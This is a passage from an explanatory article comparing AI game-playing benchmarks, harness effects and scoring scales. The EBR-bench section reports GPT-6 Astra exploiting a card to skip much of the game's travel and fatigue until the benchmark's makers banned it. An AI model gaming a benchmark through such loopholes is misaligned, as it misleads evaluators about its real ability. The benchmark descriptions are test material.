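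These programs had far more practice than any language model, and they receive a better description of the game. AlphaDefect trained on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions per character. It receives a list of every card and enemy instead of reading a screen, along with facts calculated by the game's software, such as how much damage each card would do after all modifiers. When Chen and colleagues removed the identities of cards, relics and enemies, the network never won. Without the calculated facts, its win rate fell by 8.3 percentage points. The information an agent receives from the software around it therefore matters even for a specialised program with billions of moves of practice.

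Giving a language model tools for calculation may also help. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a bot that used numerical tools written in Python and repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, another deck-building game. It would be interesting to test whether the same tools raise Astra's 17% in Slay the Spire.

Scores for specialised programs can also change when someone else runs them. Spire Mentor, which searches ahead before each move, averaged a 14% win rate across five characters in its developer's measurements. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) reports an average of 8.8% in a rerun on 400 fixed seeds per character, intended to remove differences in the game software. The rerun differed in several details, and the developer's version of the game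 was apparently more generous before the last boss, so the two win rates are hard to compare, as are results from different Pokémon livestreams.

### Earthborne Rangers

An agent's Pokémon run usually happens only once, so it can't show whether the agent would play better the next time. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues missions. Epoch AI looked for a game that models would play badly at first but with no obvious barrier to improving. Earthborne Rangers is obscure and almost entirely card-based, so walkthroughs shouldn't help models much and poor vision shouldn't hold them back much.

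A playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. It has 21 objectives, which the model has to discover itself. The model plays through a text interface and gets the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a picture of the map, a pathfinder and a folder for notes. It plays ten times, and the first eight playthroughs are practice.

A high final score could come from learning or from being good at the game already. Epoch AI therefore runs the same model again with only two playthroughs and calculates:

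learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice

A model that achieves 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. In July 2026, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI paid its human participants a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it described as "better than AI". By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 in one experimental setting, and other leading models had scores between 2 and 3. Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored higher than the median person, and have occasionally scored as high as the best person.

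Ou's headline that AI now learns "almost as much as humans" compares scores that Epoch AI calculates differently. A person can't forget the game and start again, so the human learning score is the best of the final playthroughs minus the best of the first two. People knew the first two wouldn't count and may have taken more risks in them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI considered this and found no sign in the transcripts that anyone had treated the early games as throwaways.

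Agents also kept poor notes in this game, as Claude did in Pokémon. In July, Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model reorganises its notes unprompted. The game requires very little spatial reasoning, so the poor note-taking can't be caused only by misreading the screen.

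The benchmark also shows how much a single harness setting can matter. Epoch AI compared two rules for context compaction, one that summarised the history after 250,000 tokens and another that waited until the context window was about 90% full:

| Model | Change in score with earlier compaction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
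| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

GPT-5.5's gain equals almost three objectives, about as much as most leading models gain from eight practice games. A rule that helps one model can hurt another, so applying the same rule to every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Epoch AI now gives the Fable models a longer context than the other models.

In September, Epoch AI banned a card that Astra had used to bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card, but Astra was the first model to exploit it fully, as the best human player had. Epoch AI argues that the benchmark should measure broad learning rather than "one weird trick", and its tests found that the ban had little effect on several other models' scores. The ban makes the score a better measure of all-round play. But finding a powerful strategy and sticking with it is also a result of learning, and a speedrunning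 benchmark would have rewarded Astra for it.

### ARC-AGI-3

Unlike Earthborne Rangers, which comes with a rulebook, ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The games are abstract, turn-based and divided into levels. The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

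ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Neither harness explains the games. These are Astra's scores on the semi-private set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
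|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra has nearly solved the benchmark. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Memorised walkthroughs don't explain this well, and neither does luck, because the games contain no randomness. An agent that relied on guides to succeed in Pokémon would struggle here. Astra's result shows that a 2026 model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but not how much of any particular Pokémon run came from memory.

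The gap between the columns, which ranges from 36 to 81 points, is some of the clearest evidence in any game that the harness matters, because the model and the games are the same in each row. The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper in every row. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Unlike Zhang's boulder-puzzle agent, the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of any game. It differs from the other harness in both preserving the model's reasoning and using compaction, so the scores can't separate the benefits of the two.

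Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it invented a shorthand for sequences of planned changes to moving parts, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With a third harness, called PRO-LONG, it could also run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. Gemini had built similar tools for itself in Pokémon Yellow Legacy. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

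These games are much shorter than Pokémon. People attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. A high score therefore shows that an agent can form a correct idea of how something works, but not that it would still have that idea in its notes 30,000 steps later. ARC Prize also points out that the rules are deterministic and the goals are fixed, which makes the games simpler than most real situations.

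### Two games in three dimensions

Poor vision explained many early failures in Pokémon Red, where the picture is small and the world is a grid. PokeGym tests agents in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, which has a moving camera, crowds and buildings that block the view. Its 114 tasks involve finding the way somewhere, interacting with something or locating a target. Each task starts from a saved game and allows 360 steps, with up to three commands per step. At each step, the agent gets pictures of the current views ahead, left and right, and of the previous view ahead, but no map or coordinates.

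Zhang and colleagues tested models as they were, then tried a method called GraphEvo, which rewrites part of the harness between attempts at the same task. After each attempt, a language model reads what happened and suggests changes to three things:

- **Pictures:** edits such as cropping, sharpening or raising the brightness.
- **Strategy:** written advice for the agent.
- **Actions:** short programs that combine several commands, for instance to get out of a corner.

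A small neural network predicts how well each suggestion will work, and the agent tries only the most promising one. After ten rounds, the success rate with GPT-5.4 was 60.2%, compared with 37.2% for the unaided model. The separate parts contributed by different amounts:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full GraphEvo | 60.2% |
| Without action programs | 50.4% |
| Without strategy | 47.0% |
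| Without picture edits | 39.8% |

Removing the picture edits reduced performance the most, although they only change how the picture looks and add no labels. This suggests that GPT-5.4 often failed to pick out information that was already on the screen, which could also explain why Opus 4.6 didn't recognise the switches in Victory Road. Navigation remained the hardest kind of task. GraphEvo raised its success rate only from 31% to 46%, compared with 38% to 68% for interactions.

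GraphEvo nearly doubled the success rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 17.5% to 33.2%. That seems to conflict with *Continual Harness*, in which self-refinement made the weak Flash-Lite model worse. The difference may be that each attempt in PokeGym restarts from the same save, so a bad change spoils only one attempt, whereas in *Continual Harness* it can affect the rest of the run. Qwen also practised on the same tasks it was scored on, so the improvement doesn't show that it became better at unfamiliar ones.

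One test covered a whole game, Portal, a 3D puzzle game from 2007. The player creates pairs of connected holes in walls and floors to get through a series of test chambers. On September 5, 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze announced that GPT-6 Astra had finished the game. OpenAI didn't run the experiment. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at the usual prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

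The harness gave Astra screenshots and the player's coordinates, tbreak reports. Notebookcheck says Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help. According to KOCPC, the game stayed paused while the model planned a sequence of actions, ran for a few seconds while the software carried them out, then paused again. The run took almost 24 hours but contained only about two hours of play, an average of 26 seconds of real time and two seconds of game time per model call. Astra didn't need quick reactions, but it had to predict how each plan would play out once the game resumed.

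In *LiveCraft*, Astra completed none of the Minecraft tasks from screenshots, even with pausing. The Portal run had the advantage of coordinates and lasted almost 24 hours, compared with two hours in *LiveCraft*. Portal also leads the player from one chamber to the next, so an agent rarely has to choose a goal. Running the Minecraft tasks for a full day, with coordinates, would help show which of these differences matter.

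The Portal run is still a single success, and CozyBlaze's figures don't include a success rate. People have also had nearly two decades to write Portal walkthroughs. The run is good evidence that Astra can finish a 3D game under these conditions, but little evidence of how reliably.

### Older benchmarks and the 0 to 100 scale

These results are very different from those of two years ago. BALROG, which Paglieri and colleagues released in 2024, combines six game environments and reports progress in each from 0 to 100. The hardest is NetHack. Players can raise their in-game score without getting closer to winning, so BALROG instead bases progress on the dungeon depth and experience level the agent reached, using records of how often human players who got that far went on to win. The best model at the time scored about 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra has since won the game, although not under BALROG's conditions.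 Epoch AI still includes BALROG, along with EBR-bench, among the 59 benchmarks in its index of general capability.

VideoGameBench (2025) gave models ten games from the 1990s, with raw screens and a short description of the goals and controls. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed an average of 0.48% of each game. In an easier version that paused while the model was thinking, the figure was 1.6%. An agent could average 0.48% by completing 4.8% of one game and none of the other nine, so the score hardly distinguishes between models. Since then, Fable 5 has finished FireRed from screenshots and Astra has finished Portal, so these near-zero scores no longer describe what the best models can do.

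Hugging Face's *TextQuests* tests models on classic text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. These games have no images, but the paper describes failures that resemble those in Pokémon. In Zork I, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook, and all of the frontier models struggled with the maze. In Wishbringer, models often couldn't get back down a cliff by reversing the path they had taken up it, even though that path was still in their context. The models were from 2025, but the examples show that agents can get lost for reasons unrelated to vision.

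Nearly all of these benchmarks report a number between 0 and 100, which makes them look comparable. Here is what a score of 50% means in some of them:

| Test | Meaning of 50% |
|---|---|
| SpireClimb | The agent won half of its runs |
| EBR-bench | It achieved about 10 or 11 of 21 objectives |
| PokeGym | Half of its attempts at short tasks succeeded |
| ARC-AGI-3 | It failed some levels, or used more actions than people do |
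| NetHack in BALROG | It got to a point from which about half of people go on to win |
| Pokémon in *Orak* | It reached six of the 12 events before the first badge is won |

The NetHack scale is the least intuitive. An agent may explore much of the dungeon and still score close to zero, because most people who get that far die later. On a scale that counted dungeon levels, the same agent might score 20%.

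Scores can mean different things even for the same game. *Orak*, whose 12 games include Slay the Spire, gives credit for how far the agent climbs. An agent that always dies at the final boss would do very well on that measure but score 0% in SpireClimb because it never wins. An agent that wins a third of its runs and dies early in the rest would do better in SpireClimb but could do worse in *Orak*. Averaging over a whole suite loses even more information, because 50% could mean that the agent half-finished every game or that it mastered half of them and failed completely at the others.

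The score that GraphEvo uses to compare attempts is a thoughtful attempt to combine two kinds of progress:

score = 0.5 × *v* + 0.25 × *r* + 0.25 × (1 − *I*)

Here *v* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, *I* is the share of ineffective moves, and *r* measures how often the agent recovers right after one. A failed attempt never outscores a successful one, because failures score at most 0.5 and successes at least 0.5. But an agent that completes fewer tasks can still have a higher average. An agent that moves perfectly and completes two of ten tasks averages 0.6, while one that moves as badly as possible and completes five averages 0.25. Zhang and colleagues sensibly report the plain success rate as their main result.

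### Does skill at games predict anything else?

Most people who test models on Pokémon hope to learn something about more than Pokémon. One way to check is to see whether models that play well also do well on other tests. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' ratings in Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 other benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models:

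ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models finish first, second, third and fourth in battles, and the first two trade places on a coding test. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Unrelated rankings give values around 0.

Karten and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' battle results and their scores on each benchmark. The absolute values of these correlations averaged 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. Ignoring the signs can raise the average. For example, correlations of 0.6 and −0.3 average 0.15 with their signs but 0.45 without them. With 16 models, chance alone would produce an average absolute value of about 0.2 even if battle results were unrelated to the other tests.

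The connection is probably real but moderate, and there are too few models to say much about any particular benchmark. A correlation of 0.45 among 16 models has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.77. For the highest correlation observed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.92, and the observed value is probably an overestimate because it is the largest of 49.

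The comparison also covers only competitive battles, not the adventure game. A separate study would be needed to find out what performance in the adventure game predicts, and there is little data for one. Karten and colleagues compared only five models on Emerald, and with so few, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to reach the usual threshold for significance.

*AI GameStore* (2026), a benchmark built from games made for people, reports a much closer match between game scores and other measures of AI capability. Its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of AI capability. The models' planning scores in the games had a correlation of 0.82 with Blocksworld, a planning test, and their memory scores had a correlation of 0.70 with BABILong, a test of recall from long texts. With only seven models, the confidence interval for the 0.94 runs from about 0.64 to 0.99,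 and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. There is also good reason to expect a higher correlation here than in the Pokémon comparison, which used one game and one benchmark, because combining many games and many tests averages out the quirks of each.

The best evidence that results carry over between games comes from *GENSTRAT* (2026), which uses software to generate new strategy games. It ranked models on 50 of these games, then predicted how strong each would be on ten new ones before the matches began. Over 440 matches, the predicted and actual orders had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 for ten card games without betting, which differ more from the original 50. In *SpeedrunBench*, the models' order in Pokémon had no clear relation to their order in Tuxemon. This doesn't contradict *GENSTRAT*, because *SpeedrunBench* compares only two games. A model's average over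 50 games is a good predictor of its results in similar games, and a much more reliable one than its result in a single famous game.

Predicting how well models will do useful work from their game results is harder still. Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model which does well in SpireClimb may be better prepared for work on a computer, since both require using a screen. In the same newsletter, they report how six models did on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. By contrast, Slay the Spire, which Astra wins 98% of the time at the easiest setting,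 always shows which moves are allowed and whether the player has won.
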